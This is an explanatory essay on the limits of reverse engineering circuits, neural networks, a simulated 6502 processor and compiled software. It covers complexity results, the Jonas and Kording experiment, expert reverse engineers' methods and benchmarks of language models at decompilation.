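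In principle, we could answer any question about a finite circuit's function by trying every input, but this may take too long. A circuit that adds two 32-digit binary numbers has 64 inputs, and trying every combination at a billion per second would take about 585 years. The network that recognizes handwritten digits has 784 inputs, one for each pixel. Even if each pixel could be only black or white, there would be about 10²³⁶ possible pictures.

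### Comparing two circuits

Investigators often want to know whether two circuits compute the same function, for instance to check a guess about a circuit's design. This problem is coNP-complete. It is in the class coNP because every "no" answer has a short proof, which here is an input on which the circuits disagree. It is complete for that class because a fast method of solving it would give a fast method of solving every other problem in coNP.

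Logical puzzles show why comparing circuits is hard. Suppose a puzzle has three conditions: A or B is true, A is false or B is true, and B is false. Since B must be false, the first condition requires A to be true and the second requires A to be false, so the puzzle has no solution. We can easily build a circuit that outputs 1 when A and B meet all three conditions and 0 otherwise. This circuit computes the same function as one that always outputs 0, because the puzzle has no solution.

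A fast way to compare circuits would therefore let us determine whether any such puzzle has a solution, even one with thousands of conditions. Nobody has found a method that is fast for every puzzle, and most computer scientists believe none exists. That would follow from the unproved conjecture that P is not equal to NP. Checking whether two neural networks compute the same function is also coNP-complete, according to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026).

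### Searching for circuits in neural networks

In mechanistic interpretability, a circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that produces some behaviour. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024, revised 2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied how hard it is to find circuits in layered networks like the digit recognizer. They assumed that the investigator knows every weight and can run the network with any units removed.

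These are some of the queries they considered. NP is the counterpart of coNP, in which short evidence can prove every "yes" answer.

| Query | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Do some k units or fewer give the network's answer for one particular input? | NP-complete |
| Do some k units or fewer give its answer for every input? | At least as hard |
| Can removing k units or fewer change its answer for one input? | NP-complete |
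| Does its answer for one input survive the removal of any combination of units from a chosen set? | coNP-complete, but feasible if the set is small |
| Find a circuit that gives the network's answer for one input and has at least one unit it can't do without | Tractable |
| Find the units that are active for every input in one group and for none in another | Tractable |

Trying every possibility is infeasible for most of the hard queries. For example, a network with 1,000 units has about 2.6 × 10²³ subsets of ten units. Checking that even one subset works for every input requires comparing two networks, which is already hard.

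Sometimes a hard problem becomes manageable when one of its features is small. For example, checking whether an answer survives the removal of any combination of 20 chosen units takes only about a million tests, however large the rest of the network is. But Adolfi and colleagues proved that many of the hard queries remain hard even when the network has few layers or the circuit is small. Approximation often doesn't help either, because for several queries no fast method can guarantee a result arbitrarily close to the best one.

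The tractable queries are easier because their requirements are weaker. For example, to find a circuit with at least one essential unit, we can list a network's 1,000 units in any order and imagine removing them one by one. The complete network gives the right answer and an empty one usually does not, so at some point removing a single unit must break it. We can find such a point in about ten tests by testing the network with the first 500 units removed, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and so on. The circuit just before that point works but fails without the next unit on the list, so that unit is essential, though hundreds of the circuit's other units may be unnecessary.

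Networks with loops, like those in brains, can be harder still to understand. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) examines the problem of finding the smallest set of neurons that can produce a behaviour on their own. This problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. Finding a set within a certain factor of the smallest size is also PSPACE-hard, even though that factor grows with the size of the network.

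Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) connected results of this kind to the debate over whether to study the mind by starting with its implementation or its functions. These results add a mathematical reason to heed Marr's warning about starting with neurons. A neuroscientist with a perfect wiring diagram and control over every neuron might still be unable to find the relevant circuit in a reasonable time. But they don't show that starting with functions is easier, because someone who proposes an algorithm still has to check it against the brain.

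### Obfuscation

Programmers sometimes use an obfuscator, which rewrites a program to make it harder to understand while still computing the same function. If an obfuscator were ideal, anything we could work out from the rewritten code in a reasonable time, we could also work out by trying inputs and looking at the outputs. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program.

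The proof uses a program, much like Moore's lock, that outputs a secret number β when given another secret number α, and outputs 0 otherwise. A second program, the tester, takes the code of any program, runs it on α, and outputs 1 only if the result is β.

Someone who has the code of both programs can give the lock's code to the tester, which will output 1. This works no matter how thoroughly an obfuscator has scrambled the code, because the scrambled lock still turns α into β. If they have only two closed boxes, they have no code to give the tester. They will almost certainly never guess α if it is long enough, so they can't tell the lock from a program that always outputs 0. Barak and colleagues then combined the lock and the tester into one program. They also adapted the argument to finite circuits, assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

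For some programs, then, the code always reveals something that the outputs don't. This is encouraging for reverse engineers, but the programs in the proof are artificial, and the information revealed may not be what an investigator wants to know.

Barak and colleagues also defined a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, nobody should be able to tell in a reasonable time which one the obfuscator started with. Cryptographers have since designed obfuscators that achieve this under widely accepted assumptions. Suppose an engineer builds one circuit that multiplies by repeated addition and another that multiplies by shifting, makes them the same size, and obfuscates one of them. An investigator could measure every voltage in the result and still be unable to tell in a reasonable time which method the original circuit used.

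The obfuscated circuit may still be readable. With unlimited time, an obfuscator could search through all circuits in a fixed order, starting with the smallest, and output the first one that multiplies correctly. It would turn both of the engineer's circuits into the same new circuit, which would perfectly hide which one it came from but might be easier to understand than either. The new circuit might also use neither of the original methods, so an investigator who can't identify the original lacks part of the circuit's history but may still understand what it is doing now.

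### Are trained networks easier?

The results on comparing and finding circuits concern the worst case, showing that no method is fast for every network. The proofs use networks that encode difficult puzzles, and training may rarely produce such networks. Software for solving logical puzzles handles many industrial problems with millions of variables, even though such puzzles are NP-complete in general. Trained networks may likewise have some regularity that makes their circuits easier to find.

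Nobody has a good mathematical description of the networks that training produces. Researchers who find a circuit with a fast method often can't be sure that it is the smallest one or that it matches the network on inputs they haven't tried. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses this problem with automated methods that find circuits with provable guarantees. Even the smallest circuit may not be the only good explanation, since researchers have found many competing explanations in small trained networks. After finding a circuit, researchers still have to work out what it computes.

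### Proving a stated property

Proving that a program has a particular property can be much easier than discovering what an unknown program does. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a written specification. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it only rules out a method that works for every program.

For example, we can prove that the program for repeated addition multiplies correctly by considering the quantity A + M × N. To multiply 13 by 11, the program starts with A = 0, M = 13 and N = 11, so the quantity is 143. Each round subtracts 1 from N and adds M to A, so the quantity stays the same. When N reaches 0, M × N is also 0, so A must be 143. The same reasoning applies to any two whole numbers, so this short proof covers every input.

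The shifting program also keeps this quantity constant. After two rounds, A is 39, M is 52 and N is 2, and 39 + 52 × 2 = 143. A proof that a machine multiplies correctly therefore doesn't reveal which method it uses.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a far larger example, in which Anthropic worked with the company Theorem and used its language model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source software libraries. Such proofs had previously taken experts years. According to the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026), the project began by turning existing fuzz tests, which try to crash a program by giving it many varied inputs, into formal specifications. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, with roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions.

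EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that the test programs will exit normally, without a crash or a memory error, for any input under 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. The guarantees apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) describes a similar proof for a program on x86, a much more widely used type of processor. This proof is about the machine code itself, so it doesn't depend on the compiler, the software that translates a programmer's text into that code.

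A language model can safely attempt such proofs even if it makes many mistakes. As Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction*, a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. But passing the checker doesn't show that the specification covers everything that matters. For example, a program that ignores its input and always outputs zero would meet a specification that only rules out crashes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty is choosing the right specification and model. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns errors that break a program's unstated rules. These errors are harder than usual to find, and a proof can't rule one out unless somebody first works out the rule and writes it down.

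Proving a stated property can also be hard. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* lists several such problems as coNP-complete, including whether a network's output can ever fall when an input rises. Proofs were easier for the software libraries because programmers usually have some reason to think their code won't crash, and a proof can build on that reason. Claude could also fix the code when it was wrong. Nobody wrote a trained network's weights with such a reason in mind, so anyone trying to prove something about the network may first have to discover why it is true.

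## An experiment on a chip whose design is fully known

One way to test a method is to try it on a machine that people already understand and see whether it recovers what they know. This can show how well the method works on an ordinary machine, which proofs about the hardest cases don't.

### A broken radio

The biologist Yuri Lazebnik imagined a test of this kind in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002). Researchers in his field, the study of how cells die, were publishing about 10,000 papers a year, but he felt they understood less as the facts accumulated. A mathematics teacher had once advised him to test an approach on a problem with a known solution, so he asked how biologists would repair a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components.

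Lazebnik's biologists know only that a radio is a box that should play music. They buy many working radios, open them, and sort the parts by shape and colour. Then they remove parts one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles, and note which damage stops the music. One group finds that the radio needs a long extendable metal object and names it the Most Important Component. A student elsewhere finds that some radios need a graphite object instead and work well without the metal one. The dispute ends when somebody discovers a switch that determines which of the two matters. Anyone who knows radios will probably recognize the objects as two aerials for different wavebands, but the biologists cannot learn this from their experiments.

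Eventually the biologists have a list of every part, every connection and the effect of every removal. They can replace a part that is visibly burnt. But they will probably never fix a radio in which several parts are out of tune, because those parts look normal and have normal connections. Lazebnik was almost certain that an engineer could fix it, because engineers describe circuits in a standard, quantitative language and can recognize a familiar module, such as an amplifier, in the diagram of an unfamiliar device. He never tested this, and his own radio stayed broken, partly because he had lost its circuit diagram.

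### The chip and the standard of success

Jonas and Kording replaced the radio with the 6502 processor and ran the experiments in simulation. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas explains that neuroscientists need the right data to test their methods of analysis, but can't tell whether the data are useful until they can test the methods. Using a processor was meant to get around this problem, because they can compare the results with a design that people understand at every level.

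A group called Visual6502 produced the wiring diagram. They dissolved the chip's casing in hot sulfuric acid, took 72 photographs through a microscope and traced the connections between 3,510 transistors. Neuroscientists call the equivalent map of a brain a connectome. The simulator based on the chip's diagram reproduces the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, and generates about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

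Jonas and Kording used a simulator of the chip to run ten seconds each of three games for the Atari video game console: *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They treated the games as the chip's "behaviours". Nobody played them, because the simulator was too slow and nobody had yet reconstructed the hardware that handles a player's input. In most respects the chip should have been easier to study than a brain. It has one type of transistor and no randomness, and an experimenter can measure or change anything in it.

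Lazebnik's test of understanding was whether someone could fix a broken system. Jonas and Kording mentioned this standard and Marr's three levels, but judged their own results against the account of a processor that engineering students learn. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that switch other parts on and off, including the registers and the arithmetic logic unit, which does the sums. This unit contains adders, which are made of gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording would count a method as successful if it guided them towards this hierarchy.

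*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), which responds to the experiment, defines reverse engineering as summarizing a computation faithfully and economically. A perfect simulator of the chip does not meet this standard because, although it is faithful, it describes the chip transistor by transistor, which is not economical.

### Sorting the wiring diagram

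Jonas and Kording had already written a program that sorts the elements of a wiring diagram into types, according to their connections and the distances between them. They ran it on the part of the chip that contains three registers. One type it found consisted of "clocked" transistors, which store data. Two others mostly served as inverters, or NOT gates. Another controlled the flow of data between the registers and a shared set of wires called a bus.

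The groups this method found correspond to real functions. But all the transistors are physically of one type, so a researcher would be wrong to treat the groups as different kinds of component, like different kinds of nerve cell. The groups also don't show how the processor uses its registers to carry out an instruction.

### Removing transistors one at a time

Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording damaged the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, then checked whether each game got as far as drawing its first picture:

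| Effect of the damage | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published figures add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

Damaging some of the 186 transistors stopped only *Donkey Kong*. It would be careless to call these "Donkey Kong transistors", because the 6502 came out in 1975 and the game in 1981, so nobody could have designed a transistor for it. Each transistor does a small job, such as part of an addition, for any program that needs it. Suppose one transistor matters only when the decimal flag is on, and *Donkey Kong* is the only one of the three games that uses decimal arithmetic before its first picture. Damaging this transistor would stop only *Donkey Kong* among the three, but it would also stop any other game that started with decimal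 arithmetic. Similarly, the broken carry gate was an ordinary part of an adder, but it spoiled 13 times 11 under repeated addition and not under shifting.

The 1,565 harmless removals are also easy to misread as proof that those transistors are useless. The test stopped at the first picture, so it would have missed the role of a transistor needed only later in a game. It would also have missed the role of a transistor that is on throughout the start of the game, because forcing it on changes nothing.

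*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a thought experiment J. W. Brown published in 2014, raises the same problem with larger parts. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer. She finds that all the ones with a faulty picture have a damaged video card, and correctly concludes that the card is necessary for the picture, but she still doesn't know how the card produces it.

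### Single transistors and pairs

Many neurons fire more often in response to particular things, such as edges at a certain angle. A graph of this relationship is called a tuning curve. To draw one for a transistor, Jonas and Kording counted a "spike" each time it switched on, and compared its recent spikes with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen. A few transistors switched on much more often at some brightness levels than at others. None of the five published examples is directly related to brightness, though similar results in a brain might suggest that the neurons help to control or represent it. Jonas and Kording suspected that the pattern arose because the games go through stages that differ in both brightness and the processor's work.

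They next measured how often 64 transistors switched on together during *Space Invaders*. Most pairs showed little or no correlation, as if the transistors were independent. But predictions based on that assumption were badly wrong about how often many of them would switch on at once. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak correlations between pairs and strong correlations across groups in neurons. The statistics don't reveal what an engineer knows about the chip, which is that its transistors affect one another through simple connections and are synchronized by a common clock.

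### Averages over regions

Electrodes and brain scanners often pick up the combined activity of many neurons. Jonas and Kording imitated this by averaging transistor switching within each of several regions of the chip. The averages showed rhythms that differed from region to region, and their mix of frequencies resembled that of real brain recordings. Some neuroscientists think rhythms help brain regions communicate, and some take a similar mix of frequencies as evidence that the brain stays near a tipping point between two kinds of activity. In the chip, the rhythms are by-products of the computation and reveal little about how information flows.

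The averages also served for a test of Granger causality, a common statistical method. One region is said to "Granger-cause" another if its past activity helps predict the other's future, beyond what the other's own past can predict. Some of the results were right and others were wrong:

| Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|
| The decoder affects the status bits | True |
| The registers affect the accumulator | True |
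| Two parts of the decoder communicate during *Donkey Kong* | They work independently |
| The accumulator does not affect the registers during *Pitfall* | It does |

Someone using this method on a brain would have no right-hand column to check the results against. Even the correct results show only that one region influences another, not what passes between them or what it is for.

### Recording the whole chip

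Finally, Jonas and Kording recorded all 3,510 transistors at once for a million time steps of each game. Some transistors were active and others mostly inactive, and the activity repeated in patterns that varied with the game. The recordings were far too large to interpret directly, so they approximated the activity of every transistor as a mixture of six underlying signals. They chose six because that number gave the clearest results.

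One of the six signals closely followed the processor's clock. Another followed the opposite phase of the clock, and a third followed the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. All three exist in the real design, but Jonas and Kording could identify them only by comparing the six signals with 25 that they already knew. Knowing that a chip has a clock also does little to explain how it carries out an instruction. Jonas and Kording noted that the technique only adds signals together, whereas transistors combine them in more complicated ways, and that it cannot find a hierarchy.

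### Were these fair tests?

Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that when Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some neuroscientists said they had thought of the same experiment ten years earlier, while others accused him of attacking a straw man.

*Classic video game system used to improve understanding of the brain* (2017), the journal's press release on Medical Xpress, acknowledges that the selection of methods was incomplete. Jonas and Kording describe their tools as "classic" ones that graduate students learn. They also accept that the games were a poor way to probe the chip. Starting a game uses many parts of the chip at once, so damage to any of them can have the same result. They would have learned more by making the chip repeat one arithmetical operation, or by controlling which instruction it was carrying out when they damaged it.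 They avoided writing special programs for the chip because neuroscientists can't do the equivalent with an animal.

The way Jonas and Kording judged success also has a weakness. They already knew the right answer when they decided that each method fell short of it. They didn't test how much people who had never heard of a processor could work out from the results, perhaps by combining several methods.

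Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, told Science News that comparing a brain to a processor was misleading. A brain has spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and its connections change whenever it learns. Its responses to the same situation also vary. Jonas and Kording had argued that a method that fails on a simple processor is unlikely to work on a brain. Their argument is a good reply to critics who point to the brain's greater size and noise, but it assumes that a brain is harder to study in every way.

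Brains may in one way be easier to understand than the chip. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, points out that engineers deliberately keep the layers of a computer separate. The people who designed the transistors didn't have to think about video games, so we have no reason to expect a transistor's activity to match anything on the screen. Learning and development, by contrast, gradually adjust neurons according to how the whole animal is doing, which may tie their activity more closely to things in its surroundings. For example, researchers have found neurons that respond to pictures of Jennifer Aniston. If this is right, tuning curves could be useful for brains even though they failed on the chip. The essay suggests the same may hold for trained neural networks, but acknowledges that finding such neurons falls far short of fully explaining the mechanism.

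### A better experiment on the chip

In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster argues that stronger experiments were available. An investigator could set the voltages on a single transistor and watch its output, which would quickly show how transistors work. The investigator could then do the same with a handful of transistors to discover gates such as AND and OR, and then with larger circuits such as adders. Combined with the wiring diagram, the results might give the hierarchy that engineers want.

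Much of this would be practical on a simulated chip. A circuit that adds two bytes and a carry has 17 inputs, so there are only 131,072 combinations to try. Choosing the 17 wires is harder, because the diagram doesn't mark where an adder begins and ends. Benster recognizes that this problem is worse in a brain, where nobody knows what the modules are or whether there is a neat hierarchy.

Benster also describes an experiment on young zebrafish that shows why recording alone can mislead. Researchers moved stripes beneath the fish to imitate flowing water, recorded nearly all their neurons, and used a laser to destroy small groups of those that were active during swimming. The effects varied widely, and destroying cells in one area that seemed important for swimming made the fish swim more often.

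### Studying the behaviour first

Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, accept the result of the chip experiment but blame its starting point, ten seconds of a game with no player, which they don't regard as behaviour at all. In their view, even a recording of a complete game would not have helped without a hypothesis about what the chip had to achieve. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study the game itself, including how the characters move, how the score changes and what the joystick does, before asking how the chip makes these things happen.

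Krakauer and colleagues' best example is the barn owl, which can locate a sound in the dark by the difference between its arrival times at the two ears. In 1948, Lloyd Jeffress proposed an algorithm for this. Signals from the two ears travel towards each other along a row of detectors, each of which responds only when both signals reach it together. A sound from the left reaches the left ear first, so the left signal gets further along the row before the two meet. The position of the detector that responds indicates the direction of the sound. Later experiments largely confirmed that owls have such a circuit. Krakauer and colleagues find it hard to imagine that anyone without a theory of the task would have recognized it from recordings and anatomy.

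Gerbils perform the same task with a different algorithm. Studying the behaviour therefore told researchers what to look for, but they had to look inside each animal to find its algorithm, just as we have to look at a multiplier's registers to tell repeated addition from shifting. Krakauer and colleagues agree that both kinds of work are necessary, but they object to treating an intervention as an explanation. They think neuroscientists disguise this mistake with vague verbs, writing that a circuit "underlies" or "mediates" a behaviour.

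The advice suits the owl better than the chip. Watching *Donkey Kong* closely would reveal the game's rules, but those rules are in its program, and the 6502 fetches and decodes instructions the same way for every game. An investigator might discover that something has to keep the score, then find no part of the processor that does so. They would learn more about a general-purpose machine by comparing what it does across many programs, or by running very simple ones.

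### What the failures establish

The Visual6502 team had already reverse engineered this chip by recovering its wiring from photographs, but they knew what a transistor was and how it worked. Someone who has never seen a processor, by contrast, would have no reason to look for an adder. Jonas and Kording thought better theories would have helped most, since investigators who knew that the processor had adders could have searched for them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) also concludes that the experiment was limited by the lack of a prior theory of which structures do which jobs, rather than by a lack of data.

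Software can use such knowledge. *Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists* (2023) describes a tool that looks for chains of gates passing a carry from one column of a sum to the next. The tool found the arithmetic logic unit in a simple 8-bit processor, though it did poorly on two other processors. Engineers have many more such techniques, so the failure of seven methods borrowed from neuroscience doesn't mean every method will fail. Michael Lewicki, who studies neural processing, similarly told Communications of the ACM that one group's failure to work out a microprocessor doesn't mean a whole field, developing special tools and theories over decades, will fail with the brain.

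Noise and a shortage of data, which are often blamed when a method gives a doubtful result on a brain, can't explain the failures in this experiment. Granger causality missed the accumulator's effect on the registers in recordings with no noise, and the tuning curves were misleading although the simulator could supply as much data as anyone wanted. Researchers who get similar results from a brain need a further reason to believe them. Jonas and Kording's claim about neuroscientists went no further than this. They thought neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with "the approaches they are currently taking".

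### A trained method on the same chip

Jonas and Kording hoped other researchers would use processors to test new methods, and *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) lists the 6502 simulator among the test sets for methods that infer causes from data. In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022), Wang and Kording used the simulator to test whether a neural network could learn to recognize which transistors affect which others.

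The researchers first needed a correct record of which transistors influence which, because the wiring diagram doesn't show the direction of influence. They disturbed each transistor in turn and checked which others changed during the next half-tick of the clock. The results depended on when they did this. Transistor 452 affected few or no others at two of the moments they examined, but many at a third. Only about 300 of 36,000 possible pairs showed a real influence in one stretch of *Donkey Kong*.

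Wang and Kording trained the network on pairs from one half of the chip's transistors and tested it on pairs from the other half. During the test, it received only recordings of normal activity. They scored each method by how well it ranked the real influences above the other pairs. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score about 0.01 if influences were as rare as in that stretch.

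| Method | *Donkey Kong* | *Pitfall* | *Space Invaders* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Granger causality | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Trained network | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The network did almost as well on *Pitfall* and *Space Invaders* as on *Donkey Kong*, the only game in its training data, so it had learned something about the chip rather than about one program. The improvement on Granger causality is large, but it depended on thousands of experiments that had revealed the right answers for half of the chip. Neuroscientists would need a similar set of known answers for the brain they were studying. The network also produces only a list of influences between transistors, so an investigator would still have to work out which transistors make up a register or an adder.

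## How engineers reverse engineer machines and software

People who reverse engineer software usually start from machine code, the bytes that the processor executes, rather than from voltages. They can look up what each instruction does in the processor's manual, so their task is to understand the program. Some study malicious software, and others look for security flaws in products whose makers keep the source code secret.

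### What a compiler leaves out

Suppose a programmer writes this function for a café's till, as source code in the language C:

```
struct order { unsigned price; unsigned count; };

/* Loyalty card: one coffee in eight is free. */
unsigned amount_due(struct order *o) {
    unsigned free_cups = o->count / 8;
    return o->price * (o->count - free_cups);
}
```

The compiler treats a number marked "unsigned" as one that can't be negative. If a customer orders 17 coffees at 300 pence each, two are free and the customer pays 4,500 pence for the other 15.

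For the type of processor in most desktop computers, a compiler can turn this function into 16 bytes. A disassembler translates the bytes into named instructions. Here is its output, with an explanation of each line on the right:

```
8B 57 04   mov  edx, [rdi+4]   fetch the second number
89 D0      mov  eax, edx       copy it
C1 E8 03   shr  eax, 3         shift the copy right three places
29 C2      sub  edx, eax       subtract the copy from the original
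89 D0      mov  eax, edx       move the result
0F AF 07   imul eax, [rdi]     multiply it by the first number
C3         ret                 return to the rest of the program
```

The division by eight has become a shift of three places to the right, each of which halves the number. A decompiler goes a step further than a disassembler and tries to write the instructions as source code again:

```
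uint FUN_00401000(uint *param_1) {
    return (param_1[1] - (param_1[1] >> 3)) * param_1[0];
}
```

The arithmetic has survived, but much of the rest has not:

| In the source code | In the machine code | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| The arithmetic | Every step | Exact |
| Division by 8 | A shift by three places | A safe guess |
| The count can't be negative | A shift instruction that suits such numbers | A reasonable inference |
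| The price can't be negative | Nothing, since the multiplication is the same either way | A guess |
| An order has a price and a count | Two numbers side by side in memory | A guess, since a list of two numbers looks the same |
| The names and the comment | Nothing | A guess from the rest of the program |

The 16 bytes no longer show the function's purpose either. A storage device that reserves one block in eight for error checking could use the same bytes to calculate its usable space, with the block size in place of the price. To work out the purpose, an investigator would have to look elsewhere in the program, perhaps for a pound sign that it prints next to the result.

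Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe compilation as a one-way process in which many different source texts can lead to the same machine code. To make programs faster, compilers also copy short functions into the places that use them, write out the repeated steps of a loop one after another, and delete code that has no effect. These changes can erase even the programmer's divisions between functions. A decompiler's practical aim is to produce readable code that does the same job as the original.

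### How experts fill the gaps

For *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019), Votipka, Rabin and colleagues interviewed 16 reverse engineers with at least three years' experience about how they work. Each chose a program they had recently worked on and repeated their steps while sharing their screen, and the interviewer asked about their decisions. The programs included malware and the software inside household devices. Three people used practice programs instead because their own work was confidential.

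The 16 experts began with an overview of the program. Fifteen listed its readable text, such as error messages, and its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file. Seven ran the program to see what it did. The experts then scanned the most promising parts for "beacons", familiar patterns that suggest what a piece of code is for. When they had a specific question, they usually answered it by running the program under controlled conditions, then went back to scanning with the answer in mind.

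One expert found the web addresses of Microsoft, Google and Bing in a piece of malware, followed by commands to connect to them, and recognized that the code was testing for an internet connection. Another was reading an unpromising function when he noticed numbers running from 0 to 51 and a variable named "hold". He took the numbers for a pack of cards and the variable for a poker hand, and stopped reading the function. Votipka and colleagues never saw anyone read more than 50 lines of code one by one.

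These guesses depend on knowing what programs are usually for, and experts also rely on knowing how people usually write them. One preferred to read decompiled code because he could recognize the decompiler's mistakes. If the code appeared to contain a pointless infinite loop, he blamed the decompiler, since "in programming, no one does anything all that odd". Another ignored any function that the program used in a hundred places, reasoning that it was probably an error check added by the compiler. Fifteen of the 16 experts formed theories about a program by comparing it with earlier ones.

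Experts check their important guesses. One suspected that some malware used Blowfish, a well-known encryption method, so he downloaded a public version and planned to run both on a file of zeros and compare the results. Fourteen of the experts renamed the code's variables as they learned what it did. The new names record the expert's interpretation, which may differ from the original programmer's.

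All the experts were demonstrating work they had already done, so their searches may have looked more direct than they originally were. We also can't tell from the interviews how often a first guess was wrong. But the interviews show how much knowledge experts bring to an unfamiliar program, while the methods that Jonas and Kording tried on the 6502 used no such knowledge.

### Language models as reverse engineers

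Language models are trained on a great deal of code, so they can produce similar guesses. A model might name the café's function "discounted_total". That would be a good guess for the till but misleading for the storage device, even though the bytes are the same.

Kohli and colleagues tested eight systems that use language models to recover source code. They compiled 500 C functions for nine types of processor, at five levels of optimization, with and without the names that compilers can leave in a file. This gave 45,000 test cases. They checked whether the recovered code would compile and accept the same inputs as the original, whether it gave the right outputs in tests, and whether it compiled back to the same bytes. They also measured how much easier it was to read than an ordinary decompiler's output. These are the results for five of the systems:

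| System | Compiles and accepts the inputs | Right outputs | Same bytes | Gain in readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Decompile | 64% | 58% | 22% | 0.05 |
| FidelityGPT | 47% | 35% | 17% | 0.42 |
| SK2Decompile | 53% | 33% | 19% | 0.33 |
| LLM4Decompile, with a decompiler's help | 42% | 26% | 14% | 0.10 |
| Nova | 9% | 3% | 3% | −0.29 |

Agent4Decompile, which compiles and runs its own attempts and repairs them, was the most accurate but hardly improved readability. FidelityGPT produced the most readable code, but it was right only about a third of the time. An analyst therefore can't judge recovered code by how natural it looks. Passing the tests is better evidence, though the code might still fail on other inputs. Recompiling to the same bytes as the original program is stronger evidence still, but it doesn't show that the names are right, because names don't affect the instructions.

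Results on router programs have been worse. *Statistical Analysis of Executability and Program Equivalence in Decompilation* (2026) reports that only 13.9% of the decompiled programs would compile again. The rate was 18.1% for ChatGPT-5.1 and 0.9% for a version of LLM4Decompile, a model trained specifically for decompilation.

These tests measure whether a system can rewrite a program, which it might do without working out what the program is for. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) tested understanding more directly in *Humans vs. Machines*, giving nine models two small programs that 48 people had already analysed and scoring each written explanation out of seven. The ten best people averaged 6.7 on one program and 5.5 on the other, while GPT-5.5 Pro averaged 6.8 and 6.0. Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 did about as well. These three models took about 11 minutes per program, while the best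 people took 75 and 47 minutes.

A fluent explanation can be misleading. Seventeen of the weaker models' attempts scored zero, and in 12 of these the model had made no more than two useful requests to see the program but still wrote a full account of it. The best models jumped around the program, collected a lot of code and rarely returned to what they had read, whereas people kept rereading the same functions.

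In *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) gave AI models reverse engineering tasks that required more than a plausible description, such as decoding files in an unknown format without a single error. Experts spent over 5,000 hours writing 19 new programs, averaging about 17,000 lines, so that no model could have seen them in training. They compiled these into 262 versions, many with added defences against analysis, and set six tasks for each. Without safety restrictions or a spending limit, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed all six tasks in 88.0% of single attempts, and in at least one of four attempts for 99.2% of the versions. Under the conditions available to the public, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six for 31.5% of the versions that could be graded, and Claude Fable 5.1 for 26.9%.

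The best models can therefore work out what a large, unfamiliar program does, but it can be hard to know which of their answers to trust. On 69 of the 262 versions, some of GPT-6 Astra's four attempts succeeded and others failed, and only the private grading program could distinguish them.

Weaker models depend heavily on clues that programmers leave behind. Removing names from the programs cut the scores of the four weakest models by 50% to 71% but did not change GPT-6 Astra's. Familiar code also makes the task easier. GPT-5.5 solved all eight builds of a file compressor that differed from a public one by about 200 lines, taking about 11 minutes each. It solved only three of eight builds of a new compressor of realistic size and took about 97 minutes each. Spence and colleagues conclude that recognizing a program can replace analysing it, much as recognizing Blowfish saved the human expert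 from working out an encryption method from scratch.

### Looking for the reasons behind a design

Dennett (1994), in *Cognitive Science as Reverse Engineering*, defined reverse engineering as interpreting an artifact by the "design considerations that must have governed its creation". An engineer assumes that each part is there for a reason and tries to find it. The odd step in the café's function, subtracting an eighth of the count, could be a loyalty discount or a way to reserve space for error checking. Most other calculations that could fit in 16 bytes would serve no purpose, so looking for a reason rules out many explanations but can leave more than one.

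In *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, Dennett compared interpreting machines with interpreting texts, people and the designs of living things. He thought we work out what an object is for by finding what it does best, and that this is more reliable than asking what its maker intended. Critics replied with evidence from psychology and archaeology that people do rely on makers' intentions. The interviews with reverse engineers support both sides. The expert who compared the malware with Blowfish was examining what the code could do, while the one who refused to believe that a loop was pointless was thinking about programmers' habits.

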